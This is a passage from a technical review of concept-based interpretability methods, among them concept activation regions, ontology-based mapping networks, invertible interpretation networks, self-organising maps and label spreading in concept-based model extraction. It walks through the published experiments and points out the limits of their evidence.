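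A heartbeat recording contains the same kind of beat if it starts a moment later, and some networks give exactly the same output for both recordings. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, found that concept classifiers, flat or curved, can still give different results for the two. The results are guaranteed to match only in layers whose activations don't change with the shift. In other layers, averaging the classifier's results over shifted copies of the input removes the mismatch, and curved regions needed fewer copies than CAVs.

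### Which pixels put a picture in the region?

The density also makes it possible to draw a heatmap for one concept. For a zebra in tall grass, a heatmap for "striped" should highlight the body and leave out the grass. Crabbé and van der Schaar treat $\rho(f_1(x))$ as the output of a model that takes pixels as input, and then apply an existing heatmap method to it. They mostly use Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from a blank baseline image $\bar x$ to the real image $x$ and adds up each pixel's contribution along the way. The contributions $c_i$ satisfy

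$$\sum_i c_i = \rho(f_1(x)) - \rho(f_1(\bar x)),$$

so pixels with a positive contribution raise the concept density. The baseline is a black image for digits and a heavily blurred copy of the photograph for birds.

The support vector classifier can't replace the density here because its output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope. The researchers first tried a density built only from the support vectors, but the contributions often vanished because a Gaussian kernel falls off quickly and many pictures are far from every support vector. They therefore use all the concept examples, up to 250 of each kind.

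Heatmaps for concepts differed from heatmaps for the network's output, with correlations below 0.25 in absolute value. Heatmaps for different concepts also mostly differed from one another. The heatmaps for loops and curvature in digits were an understandable exception, with a correlation of 0.71.

Some of the bird heatmaps for breast colour highlighted pixels outside the breast, perhaps partly because of the labels. Crabbé and van der Schaar used labels that are identical for all birds of a species, so a model can predict the colour of the wings from the head. Saralajew and colleagues used the same kind of labels to train concept predictors that received only a small patch of the photograph at a time, and found that the predictors used the bird's head as a stand-in for its body, wings and tail.

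### How accurate are the regions?

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their method on three networks. One recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, and its concepts are loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. Another sorts electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings of single heartbeats into normal and abnormal, with four types of abnormal beat as concepts. The third is an Inception-v3 network that classifies the birds in CUB, with the usual 112 attributes as concepts. In several layers of each network, they fitted a Gaussian-kernel classifier and a linear one for each concept, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples, and tested both on a balanced set of 100 new examples.

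The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate, especially in the later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this pattern to the early layers of these networks having more units. When a layer has many more units than there are examples, a flat boundary can separate almost any two sets of points. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear classifiers fitted the training examples of all 148 tested concepts without error. Such a fit is not evidence that a concept is linear, so a test of linearity has to measure accuracy on new examples.

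In the last hidden layer of the bird network, the kernel classifiers were right 93% of the time, and tuning their settings didn't improve this. Their advantage over linear classifiers evidently depends on the network, since it nearly disappeared in another bird network, ResNet-50. There the kernel classifiers averaged 89% and the linear ones 87%, each with an uncertainty of one point. Part of the advantage may also come from the fitting, because the linear classifiers used a different algorithm (stochastic gradient descent with fixed settings). Using the same support vector algorithm with a linear kernel would have shown how much the curved boundary contributed.

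A small experiment with text is harder to interpret. It used a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the concept was the presence of positive adjectives. A region fitted to 90 sentences with such adjectives and 90 without them classified 87% of 60 new sentences correctly. However, the sentences without positive adjectives came from poems, so the region may partly separate poetry from prose. For larger language models, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) found in *From Directions to Regions* that a broad concept such as emotions can spread over several neighbouring regions.

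### Do the scores measure the same thing?

The most striking numbers in favour of regions come from a comparison of TCAR with TCAV in the last hidden layer. For every pair of a class and a concept, Crabbé and van der Schaar computed both scores and the true share of the class that shows the concept according to human labels. They then measured how closely each score follows the true share:

| Dataset | Correlation of TCAR with true share | Correlation of TCAV with true share |
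|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

For example, TCAV linked American crows with yellow wings and missed the link between the digit 2 and curvature. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the networks learned the right associations between classes and concepts, and that TCAV gives the false impression that they didn't.

The comparison favours TCAR by design, because the true share is what TCAR estimates. Suppose a share $p$ of a class shows the concept. The classifier recognises the concept in a share $t$ of the pictures that have it, and wrongly reports it in a share $e$ of those that don't. With enough pictures, the score is

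$$\text{TCAR} = t\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (t-e)\,p.$$

This is a straight line in $p$. If $t$ and $e$ are the same for every class and concept, the correlation with the true share is exactly 1 for any classifier that is better than chance, even one with $t = 0.6$ and $e = 0.4$. It drops below 1 only when these rates vary between classes or concepts. A high correlation shows that the region matches the labels, which the accuracy tests already measured more directly.

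TCAV estimates how often a small step along the CAV raises the class score. It counts only whether the class score rises, so yellow wings gets a TCAV score of 1 for crows if the step has a tiny positive effect on every crow image, even though no crow has yellow wings. That would be a poor estimate of how many crows have yellow wings, but it could correctly describe the network's sensitivity. It could also be wrong about the sensitivity, for instance because a flat boundary fits the concept badly. We can't tell which is true by comparing the TCAV score with human labels.

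TCAR has the opposite limitation, since its formula doesn't contain $f_2$, the part of the network after the chosen layer. Randomizing the weights of $f_2$ would ruin the network's output but leave every TCAR score unchanged. TCAR therefore measures whether a concept is present, not whether the network uses it. Crabbé and van der Schaar also define a sensitivity for curved regions, but they left it out of this comparison.

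The true shares are also less informative than they sound. In the digit data, every picture of the same digit gets the same labels, so every 2 counts as having a loop however someone wrote it. The bird labels come from a majority vote within each species, a method Koh and colleagues introduced. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", all crows get it. Every true share in these two datasets is therefore 0 or 1. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels agree with the labels of the individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. A flexible region could match the voted labels just by collecting the clusters of the right species, so a match may not show whether the concept was already in the network or was learned from the labels. Only the heartbeat data have shares between 0 and 1, and the correlation there is based on eight pairs of class and concept.

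The regions can't depend mainly on the scenery behind the birds, because the correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.82 when the researchers cut out the birds and pasted them onto random backgrounds.

### Prostate cancer grades

Crabbé and van der Schaar also propose using concept regions to check whether a network agrees with established science. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 American men with prostate cancer that had not spread to other organs. The inputs were age, the result of a blood test, the stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which pathologists assign to tumour tissue by its appearance. The network predicts whether the patient died of the cancer. Doctors also use a grade from 1 to 5 for how likely the cancer is to spread, and the five grades served as concepts. The grade wasn't among the inputs, but it follows from the Gleason scores by a fixed rule:

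| Grade | Gleason scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | sum of 6 or less |
| 2 | 3 first, then 4 |
| 3 | 4 first, then 3 |
| 4 | sum of 8 |
| 5 | sum of 9 or more |

With 250 positive and 250 negative examples per grade, the classifiers identified the grades of new patients with 90% to 100% accuracy. TCAR scores associated higher grades with death, and the density-based importance scores ranked the Gleason scores as the most important inputs overall. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network learned the grading system on its own.

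The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The two Gleason scores determine the grade, so a classifier could also recover it from a layer that merely passes the scores along. Fitting the same classifiers to the raw inputs would show whether the network had made the grades any easier to recover. We would also expect the TCAR result if the region contains the right patients, because men with higher grades die of the disease more often.

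The classifiers in this case study also used a linear kernel, so each region was one side of a flat boundary, as with a CAV. A flat boundary was enough even for the middle grades, which would have needed a curved one if the layer had arranged patients along a single line from mild to severe. The layer has 100 units, so it can arrange patients in other ways.

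## How can a small neural network translate activations into concepts?

A kernel classifier finds a curved region by comparing each new activation vector with stored examples. A small neural network can also learn a curved boundary, and it doesn't need to keep the examples. For the four animals, two hidden units are enough. Let them compute

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ h_1 - h_2), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - h_1).$$

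Both $u_1$ and $u_2$ are 0 for the tiger and the zebra, while the cow has $u_1 = 1$ and the lion has $u_2 = 1$. An output unit that outputs "striped" when $0.5 - u_1 - u_2 > 0$ classifies all four animals correctly.

In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) train a small neural network for each concept, called a mapping network, on the activations of the explained network. They then use logic to derive the explained network's output from the concepts.

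### Three networks and a vocabulary for trains

The test case is a set of computer-generated drawings of trains on photographic backgrounds, with some pixels missing. Three convolutional networks each learned to recognise one type of train (A, B or C) from 25,000 drawings. Each is right on about 99% of new drawings.

The concepts come from an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary with rules that connect its terms. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wrote this one themselves. Some of its terms are:

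| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Passenger car | a wagon with at least one circle inside |
| Freight wagon | a wagon with shapes inside that aren't circles |
| War train | has a passenger car and a reinforced car (double walls) |
| Freight train | has at least two freight wagons |
| Long train | has at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons |
| Type A | a war train or an empty train |
| Type B | a passenger train, or a train that is both long and freight |

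Each of the three networks was trained with only the labels for its own type. If their activations encode war trains or freight wagons, that is because these concepts helped with the task or were correlated with something that did.

A mapping network takes as input all the activations that the fully connected layers at the end of the explained network receive or produce, about 10,500 numbers. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried two designs, a single neuron and a network with three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. For each of 11 concepts, they used 800 labelled drawings for training, 200 for choosing between candidate maps and 1,000 for testing, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

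### Relevant concepts are easier to find

They expected the maps to succeed mainly for concepts relevant to the explained network's task. A concept is relevant to an output if some set of facts about a train doesn't imply the output alone, but does once the concept is added, without causing a contradiction. For example, being a freight train doesn't imply type B, but being a long freight train does, so "long train" is relevant to type B.

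Relevant concepts generally had the highest accuracy. Accuracy for the four best concepts in each network ranged from 93.7% to 99.5%. No map reliably detected cars with an open roof, a concept irrelevant to all three types.

Maps identified reinforced cars more accurately in the type A network, where they are relevant, and rural trains more accurately in the type C network. Some concepts may be easier to recognise than others, but that can't explain these differences, because they are between networks for the same concept. The maps had the same designs and number of examples each time, so the differences must come from the activations.

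Two concepts were exceptions. "Has a long wagon" was hard to extract from the type B network although it is relevant, perhaps because the network can use "long train" and "passenger train" instead. "Long train" was easy to extract from the type C network although it is irrelevant, because most type C trains in the dataset are long. A map may therefore succeed only because the concept correlates with the network's task.

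De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also trained convolutional networks to recognise the same concepts directly from the drawings. The mapping networks were usually more accurate, especially with few examples, even though the convolutional networks' design was chosen from 22 options. Someone who already has the explained network can therefore usually learn to recognise the concepts from fewer examples by using a mapping network. The result is weaker evidence about what the explained network encodes, because the mapping networks build on layers trained on 25,000 drawings, while the convolutional networks were trained on at most about 1,000.

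To check what the maps respond to, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite covered parts of each drawing with a grey square and recorded how the map's output changed. The output of a map for passenger cars dropped when the square covered the wagon with the circle. For a train with two long wagons, the output of a map for "has a long wagon" dropped only when the square partly covered both. They judged that they could make sense of the pattern in 94% of the images, though they judged by eye and knew which concept to look for.

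### Input Reduce

With 10,480 inputs, the three-layer map has 104,871 adjustable numbers and only 800 examples to fit them. It might do better with fewer inputs, and a short list of inputs would also show where in the network the concept is. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite search for a good one with a procedure called Input Reduce.

The search starts at the explained network's last layer. It trains a map on all the neurons there and measures its accuracy on the validation examples. It then ranks the inputs by how much disturbing each one worsens the map's performance, drops the lowest 20%, and trains again. It keeps a set of inputs as the best so far if the set gives higher accuracy, or equal accuracy with fewer inputs. After several rounds in a row without improvement, the search moves one layer back and starts again with that layer's neurons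 plus the best set. It ends when a whole layer brings no improvement or there are no layers left.

| Network | Concept | Accuracy with all inputs | Inputs kept | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | War train | 97.2% of 1,000 drawings | 4 of 10,480 | 99.3% |
| A | Empty train | 99.4% | 2 of 10,480 | 99.4% |
| A | Has a freight wagon | 93.7% | 453 of 10,480 | 92.6% |
| B | Freight train | 95.2% | 1,247 of 10,464 | 94.9% |
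| B | Has a freight wagon | 96.8% | 2,374 of 10,464 | 96.3% |
| C | Mixed train | 94.8% | 14 of 10,608 | 97.5% |

On average, the procedure kept 5% of the inputs. It kept 14 neurons or fewer for six of the twelve concepts and between 453 and 2,374 for the other six, which included all four concepts in the type B network. A three-layer map with four inputs has only 111 adjustable numbers, which probably explains why accuracy for war trains went up.

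Each of these lists contains enough neurons to read a concept, but other neurons may carry it too. The search begins at the output, so it favours late layers, which may well be the right place to look. Bíla and Farkaš (*In Search of Meaning*) fitted kernel classifiers to every layer of a small digit network and found that accuracy for concepts rose towards the output.

### Did the maps have to be non-linear?

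De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite write that linear combinations of activations are "in general insufficient" for extracting concepts like theirs, but their experiments don't test this. One of their two designs is a single neuron with a sigmoid output, which is a linear classifier because it classifies an example as positive whenever a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They used validation examples to choose between the designs and don't report results for each separately.

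A later experiment suggests that a linear map would often have been enough. *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2025) tested whether single neurons in a network for type A trains could separate trains with a concept from trains without it. For each concept, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite took the 20 best neurons and fitted a linear classifier to each one alone. The classifiers averaged 97% accuracy for war trains, 98% for passenger cars, and 99% for both reinforced cars and empty trains. Picking the best 20 of about two million neurons inflates these accuracies, but it probably doesn't fully explain them, because the same selection reached only 61% for open-roofed cars.

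For these concepts, a curved boundary could add at most two or three points. The type B network might be different, since its concepts were spread over hundreds of neurons, but nobody seems to have compared the two designs on that network.

### From concepts to a logical justification

The ontology turns the maps' answers into an argument. Suppose the type B network classifies a drawing as type B, and the maps report that the train is long, that it is a freight train and that it isn't a passenger train. A reasoning program then looks for a justification, which is a smallest possible set of rules and observations that implies the output:

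1. The train is a long train (observed).
2. The train is a freight train (observed).
3. A train that is both long and freight is a long freight train (rule).
4. Passenger trains and long freight trains are type B (rule).

If any one of these is removed, "type B" no longer follows. The list doesn't include the observation that it isn't a passenger train because the conclusion follows without it.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran this on 1,000 drawings per network, all showing trains of the type in question. A drawing often has more than one justification, and they counted a justification as correct if the maps were right about every concept in it.

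| Network | All correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A justification is "correct" here if it is true of the train. The types follow from the concepts by definition, so accurate concept maps will nearly always yield a correct justification when the network's output is right. Equally accurate maps that used the drawings instead of the explained network would produce the same table. The justification could also be correct even if the network had reached "type B" in some other way.

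De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite accept this. They describe the justifications as plausible accounts of how the network might have reached its output, not necessarily how it did, and compare them to the reasons people come up with for a choice only when asked. I think that's fair, but it means the logic adds less than it appears to, because we only assume that the derivation, though rigorous, reflects the network's computation.

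### Learning the rules and changing the activations

Many domains have no existing ontology, so Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, learn the rules as well. They collect the mapping networks' outputs for many inputs and use a program to search for logical rules that reproduce the output of the network being explained.

One set of rules in the slides of Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, uses only facts about wagons. By these rules, a train is type A if it meets two conditions:

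- It has a passenger car or no freight wagon.
- It has a reinforced car or no passenger car.

This is equivalent to the original definition. A train with a passenger car already meets the first condition and needs a reinforced car to meet the second, which makes it a war train. A train without a passenger car already meets the second condition and must have no freight wagon to meet the first, so all its wagons are empty.

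With concepts for whole trains, such as "war train", the learned rules agreed with the type A network on 99.8% of inputs. With wagon concepts, agreement averaged 94.6% but varied by about ten points, so some runs probably found much worse rules. Even 99.8% agreement is weak evidence about how the network classifies trains, because the network is about 99% accurate, so any correct definition of type A would agree with it about that often. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite later remarked that rules learned this way mostly capture correlations between the concepts and the output.

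They address this in a 2025 experiment by overwriting activations. For each concept, they select the neurons whose activations differ most clearly between trains with and without it, and set each one to its median value for trains that have the concept. For example, if the type A network uses reinforced cars as the ontology does, overwriting the 18 neurons for that concept should change its answer to type A when a train has a passenger car but no reinforced car. It did so in 99.8% of such cases. For passenger cars, the figure was 92.8%. When the ontology implied that the answer should stay the same, it did in at least 98% of cases for every concept tested.

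This is much better evidence that the network uses a concept than a justification is. It also worked outside the train drawings. A standard image classifier recognised 70% of photographs of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a dog breed, but only 36% after the researchers blacked out the dogs' faces. Overwriting 109 neurons for "ridgeback face" raised this to 64%. Doing the same with photographs of other breeds would show whether the change restores the missing face information or just makes the classifier more likely to label any picture "ridgeback".

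De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also used mapping networks to see how one concept affects another. When they injected "empty train" into trains with passenger cars, the map for passenger cars switched to "absent" in 95.6% of cases. When they injected "passenger car" into empty trains, the map for empty trains switched in only 2%. They conclude that the network has learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that a train with a passenger car isn't empty. The two statements are logically equivalent, so the asymmetry comes from how the network computes them, or possibly from the maps. If the map for passenger cars takes input from some of the neurons that the researchers overwrote, it will switch even if the rest of the network doesn't change.

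### Invertible interpretation networks

A mapping network can't make such changes itself. Many activation vectors produce the same "yes", so the map can't be run backwards to find the one that has the concept and is otherwise unchanged. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) solves this with an invertible non-linear map $T$. It turns the activation vector $h$ into a new vector with the same number of dimensions, and its inverse $T^{-1}$ recovers $h$ exactly.

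It may seem surprising that a neural network can have an exact inverse. The trick is to change only part of the vector at a time, by an amount that depends only on the rest. For the four animals, two such steps are enough to straighten out the stripes:

$$y_1 = h_1 + 2 - 2h_2, \qquad y_2 = h_2 + y_1(3 - y_1).$$

| Animal | Striped | $(h_1, h_2)$ | $(y_1, y_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | yes | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
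| Zebra | yes | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Lion | no | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cow | no | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

In the new coordinates, the striped animals are the ones with $y_2 > 1.5$, so a straight line separates them. To go back, compute $y_1(3 - y_1)$ again and subtract it from $y_2$ to get $h_2$, then use $h_2$ to recover $h_1$. In the real method, small neural networks compute the amounts to add and rescale the values. These networks can be as complicated as necessary because going back never requires inverting them.

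We can add stripes to the cow by raising $y_2$ from 0 to 2. Mapping the result back gives the activation vector $(5, 2)$, which the network classifies as a zebra under the same class scores as before. But $(5, 2)$ is far from the activation vector of every animal in the example. Because the map is invertible, each edit corresponds to some activation vector, though that vector may be unlike any the network normally produces.

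Esser and colleagues reduce this problem by training $T$ so that its output follows a standard normal distribution. They also divide the output into blocks, one for each concept and a residual block for everything else. To give a block its meaning, they use pairs of images that share a concept, such as two animals of the same species. For such a pair $a$ and $b$, the training aims for

$$z^b = \sigma z^a + \sqrt{1 - \sigma^2}\,\varepsilon$$

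in the concept's block, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the two should be. In all other blocks the pair should be unrelated. If no suitable pairs exist, a user can draw two sketches that differ in the concept, for instance one with round curves and one with angular ones, and a style-transfer program applies both styles to the training images.

In a network that recognises coloured digits with about 97% accuracy, random changes to the digit block made the answer jump from digit to digit, while random changes to the colour block almost never changed it. The network is therefore nearly insensitive to colour, which the accuracy of a concept map could not have shown. The same test found that a ResNet-50 animal classifier was insensitive to greyness but not to roundness.

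The main weakness is the assumption that blocks are independent. Esser and colleagues applied a version trained without concept pairs to photographs of celebrities and moved along a direction for "more beard". In three of four examples the person's gender changed too, because beards and gender are strongly correlated in the data. The problem would be worse for the train concepts, since "war train" implies "has a passenger car" and no map can make them independent.

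The translator is also a deep network that nobody can interpret. Schwalbe requires a concept map to be simple enough that it doesn't add much uninterpretable complexity, and $T$ hardly meets this requirement. However, one can test its edits by running the rest of the explained network on them.

Later work extended the design. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) uses invertible networks to recover the information a layer discards as well as what it encodes. *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) applies them to sentences. Training with labelled groups, such as sentences about water or food, separated the groups better than training without labels.

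### Self-organising maps

Mapping networks and invertible networks use concept information during training. In *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, d'Aquin (2023) instead builds a map of the activation space and then looks for the concepts.

A self-organising map is a grid of units, here 15 by 15, and each unit holds a vector as long as the activation vector. For every training input, the unit vector most similar to the activation vector moves closer to it, and the vectors of neighbouring units on the grid move a little too. After many inputs, similar activation vectors end up at the same unit or nearby ones.

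D'Aquin then counts how often each unit wins over the whole dataset, which gives the base map, and how often it wins for examples of one concept, which gives the concept map. If $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the shares of wins that unit $i$ has in the base map and the concept map, the relative entropy

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

measures how much they differ. With one unit for each of the four animals and equally many pictures of each, every $q_i$ is 1/4. The striped pictures split evenly between two units, so $D = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It doesn't matter that these units are in opposite corners of the activation space, because the measure works for a region of any shape or number of pieces.

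D'Aquin chose relative entropy over three other measures because it rose consistently towards the output for the classes the network was trained to predict. One test network used painters' biographies to predict whether a major museum shows their work, with 72.6% accuracy. "Painters from Florence" stood out in its last layer, which might reflect a shortcut. "Abstract art" stood out in the early layers but not in the last, perhaps because biographies of abstract painters use distinctive words that matter little for the prediction.

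In a second network, which estimates people's age from photographs, ethnicity had higher relative entropy than gender on average. D'Aquin takes this as a sign that ethnicity matters more to the network, but notes that the ethnic groups in the dataset may differ in age.

A simpler problem with this comparison is that the measure depends on the size of the group. If a concept covers a share $s$ of the dataset, no $p_i$ can exceed $q_i / s$, so $D$ can't exceed $\ln(1/s)$. That limit is 0.69 for a group with half of the images and 1.61 for a group with a fifth of them. Small groups also score high by chance. If 20 randomly chosen painters land on 20 different units of an evenly used grid, $D$ is $\ln(225/20) \approx 2.4$. Some of the artistic movements in the painter test had little more than 20 members. Comparing each concept with random groups of the same size would correct for this.

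## How can a concept map be learned from few labelled examples?

A self-organising map arranges the activation vectors first and uses the concept labels only afterwards. The concept activation regions and mapping networks needed hundreds of labelled examples per concept from the start, and someone has to label each one by hand. Activation vectors take very little effort to collect, because anyone with the explained network can run it on any number of unlabelled inputs.

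The easiest option is to leave out unlabelled inputs. De Santis and colleagues, for example, fit their concept layer only to the labels available for their images. Semi-supervised learning instead fits a model to a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones.

Unlabelled vectors can help because they show how the data are arranged, even though they contain no information about what "striped" means. If the vectors form tight clumps separated by empty space, and each clump is either all striped or all plain, then one label per clump is enough. Researchers call this condition the cluster assumption, and it is closely related to the smoothness requirement behind concept activation regions. Striped examples can be in separate clumps, such as one for tigers and one for zebras, as long as each clump gets its own label. The number of labels needed therefore depends on the number of clumps,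 not on the number of values the concept can take.

### Label spreading

Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, turned the cluster assumption into a short algorithm, now known as label spreading. For a concept with two values, it works like this:

1. Give each pair of activation vectors a link whose weight is the Gaussian kernel, $W_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. A point has no link to itself.
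2. Add up the weights at each point to get its total $d_i$, and divide each weight by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. The results form a matrix $S$.
3. Write the known labels into a list $Y$, with +1 for "striped", −1 for "plain" and 0 for unlabelled points. Starting from $F = Y$, repeat the update $F \leftarrow aSF + (1-a)Y$ until the scores stop changing.
4. Call a point striped if its final score is positive.

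In each round, a point's new score mixes its neighbours' scores with its original label, in proportions set by a number $a$ between 0 and 1. If a concept has several values, each point gets one score per value and takes the value with the highest score.

Take four points in a chain, with link weights 1, 0.1 and 1. The first point has the label +1, the last has −1, and the two in the middle have none. The totals are 1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1, so the strong links become $1/\sqrt{1.1} \approx 0.953$ and the weak one becomes $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.091$. With $a = 0.8$, the second point's score swings back and forth at first (0.76, 0.10, 0.59, 0.17) before it settles. To find where it settles, note that the chain is symmetric, so $F_3 = -F_2$ and $F_4 = -F_1$. The final scores must satisfy

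$$F_1 = 0.8 \times 0.953\,F_2 + 0.2, \qquad F_2 = 0.8\,(0.953\,F_1 - 0.091\,F_2),$$

which gives $F_1 \approx 0.44$ and $F_2 \approx 0.31$. The two unlabelled points therefore score about +0.31 and −0.31, and the sign changes at the weak link.

Copying the label of the nearest labelled point would have given the same answer here. The two methods give different answers if we move the weak link to the end, so that the weights are 1, 1 and 0.1. The third point's only labelled neighbour is the last point, which is negative, so copying would label the third point negative. But the third point gets a score of about +0.08, because it has a strong link to the second point, which has a strong link to the first. Unlabelled data help because labels can spread through them, as the positive label did here through the second point.

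Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for the final scores, $F = (1-a)(I - aS)^{-1}Y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the starting scores don't matter. They demonstrate the method on two interlocking crescents of points with one label each. A nearest-neighbour classifier and an SVM with a Gaussian kernel both misclassify parts of the crescents, while label spreading classifies each crescent correctly along its full length. Label spreading also made fewer errors than both on 3,874 images of handwritten digits, with 4 to 50 of them labelled.

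In these comparisons, Zhou and colleagues gave every method its best settings for the data, because they knew of no reliable way to choose settings with so few labels. Anyone who uses label spreading in practice has the same problem, since the width $\sigma$ determines which points count as neighbours and a handful of labels can hardly show whether $\sigma$ is right.

### From activations to concepts to outputs

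Kazhdan and colleagues use label spreading in concept-based model extraction (CME). They aim to build a complete substitute for the explained network. The substitute first predicts concepts from the network's activations, then predicts the network's output from those concepts.

For the first half, CME records the activation vectors of all training inputs at every layer and fits a separate map $g_i^l$ for each concept $i$ and layer $l$. With 5 layers and 6 concepts, that makes 30 maps. For each concept, it then keeps only the layer where the map makes the fewest errors:

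$$l_i = \arg\min_l \ \text{error}(g_i^l).$$

CME can therefore extract different concepts from different layers. It learns separate maps for each concept, so what it learns about one doesn't help with another.

CME then runs the chosen maps on all training inputs, including the unlabelled ones, and trains a decision tree or a logistic regression to predict the explained network's outputs from the predicted concepts. This step needs no further concept labels. A person can read the finished tree, which for a network that recognises shapes splits only on the shape concept.

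The main measure of success is fidelity, the share of new inputs on which the substitute gives the same output as the explained network:

| Explained network | CME | Net2Vec | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, shape | 100.0% | 24.5% | not tested |
| dSprites, shape and scale | 99.3% | 38.3% | not tested |
| Birds | 74.4% | 73.8% | 77.5% |

### A hundred labelled sprites

For dSprites, Kazhdan and colleagues kept only some of the positions and orientations, which left 36,864 pictures, and used the concept labels of 100 random ones. So few labels may be enough because the second network sorts pictures into only 18 classes (three shapes in six sizes). If its later layers form one cluster per class, each cluster gets five or six of the 100 labelled pictures on average, and the chance that at least one cluster gets none is about 6%. Plots of the later layers show separate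 clusters for the three shapes.

These conditions are close to ideal for the method. In the first network, the concept is the output, so the map only has to recover classes the network has already separated. In the second, shape and scale together determine the output exactly. The near-perfect fidelity shows that CME can recover such concepts from few labels, but most networks don't come with a list of concepts that defines their task.

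CME outperformed Net2Vec, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using curved rather than linear boundaries. The Net2Vec baseline could use only convolutional layers, while CME could also use the two fully connected layers that follow them. The baseline also averaged each filter's activations over the whole image, which discards much of the information about shape. Finally, it split each concept into yes-or-no questions, fitted a logistic regression to each, and returned the value with the highest score.

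The baseline, Net2Vec, may have had another problem. It was right 24.5% of the time, while guessing among the three equally common shapes would be right 33% of the time. It did better on the second network, where guessing among 18 classes would be right less than 6% of the time.

For the first network, we also know that a linear map for shape exists, because the network's own output layer is one and is right 100% of the time. Training a linear classifier on that same layer would have shown whether 100 labels are enough to find such a map.

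### Concepts the network doesn't need

CME's maps were accurate for the concepts that each network needed and poor for the others, such as position. Kazhdan and colleagues take this as a sign that CME extracts what the network has learned. That is plausible, but label spreading can also miss information that is present in the activations. Suppose each clump of activations contains one shape, and horizontal position increases steadily from one side of the clump to the other. A linear map could easily recover the position, but label spreading would tend to give the whole clump similar scores because its points are all linked through their neighbours.

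A follow-up makes the first explanation more likely. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) replaced label spreading with boosted decision trees, which learn only from labelled examples and don't rely on clumps. It used 500 labelled pictures and three tasks that depended on the concepts to different degrees. The substitutes predicted the task labels well for all three tasks, but their accuracy for a concept fell as the task depended less on it.

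In the same study, concept bottleneck models needed labels for almost 40% of the training pictures before their average concept accuracy passed 60%. They had to learn the concepts from pixels, while CME starts from features that the explained network has already learned. The saving in labels therefore depends on that network. A concept needs few labels if separating its values helped the network perform its own task.

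### Birds, and errors that add up

For the bird network, Kazhdan and colleagues used 15 labelled photographs of each of the 200 species. That is 3,000 photographs, or a quarter of the dataset, which is not really "few labels". Choosing a fixed number per species also ensures that every species is included. If the photographs were picked at random, it would take about 1,200 on average to get at least one of each species.

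They also dropped label spreading for this network because logistic regression worked better. Logistic regression has a flat boundary and ignores unlabelled examples, so the bird result does not test non-linear maps or semi-supervised learning, although it appears under the same name as the dSprites results. CME and Net2Vec were both sets of logistic regressions here, and the 0.6-point difference between them is far smaller than the uncertainty of about 3 points in each.

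The bottleneck model is a more informative comparison. Koh and colleagues had trained it on the same birds, and nobody fitted it to the explained network's outputs, yet it agreed with that network more often than CME did. As with the learned rules for trains, accurate models agree on most inputs, so a fidelity of around 75% is weak evidence that CME describes how the explained network works.

Fidelity was much lower than on dSprites partly because small errors in many concepts add up. Suppose a map is right about shape for 90% of pictures and about scale for 90%. If both errors fall on the same pictures, 10% of pictures have a wrong concept. If they fall on different pictures, the average accuracy per concept is still 90%, but 20% of pictures have a wrong concept, and a model that needs both concepts will get about 80% of its outputs right.

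Kazhdan and colleagues therefore propose a measure they call misprediction overlap. It is the share of test inputs with at least $m$ relevant concepts wrong:

$$\text{MPO}(m) = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } m \text{ or more wrong concepts}}{\text{number of inputs}}.$$

In the example, MPO(1) and MPO(2) are both 10% in the first case. In the second, MPO(1) is 20% and MPO(2) is 0%. The effect is much larger with 112 concepts. A map that is 99% accurate for each concept, with independent errors, would get every concept right for only 32% of birds.

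CME's maps got at least four concepts wrong for a quarter of the test birds (MPO(4) = 25%). Net2Vec's MPO($m$) was within a percentage point of CME's for every $m$, and the bottleneck model did better than both. The measure depends on which concepts count as relevant. Kazhdan and colleagues counted all 112, but an error in a concept that doesn't affect the output doesn't harm the substitute.

### The 14% improvement

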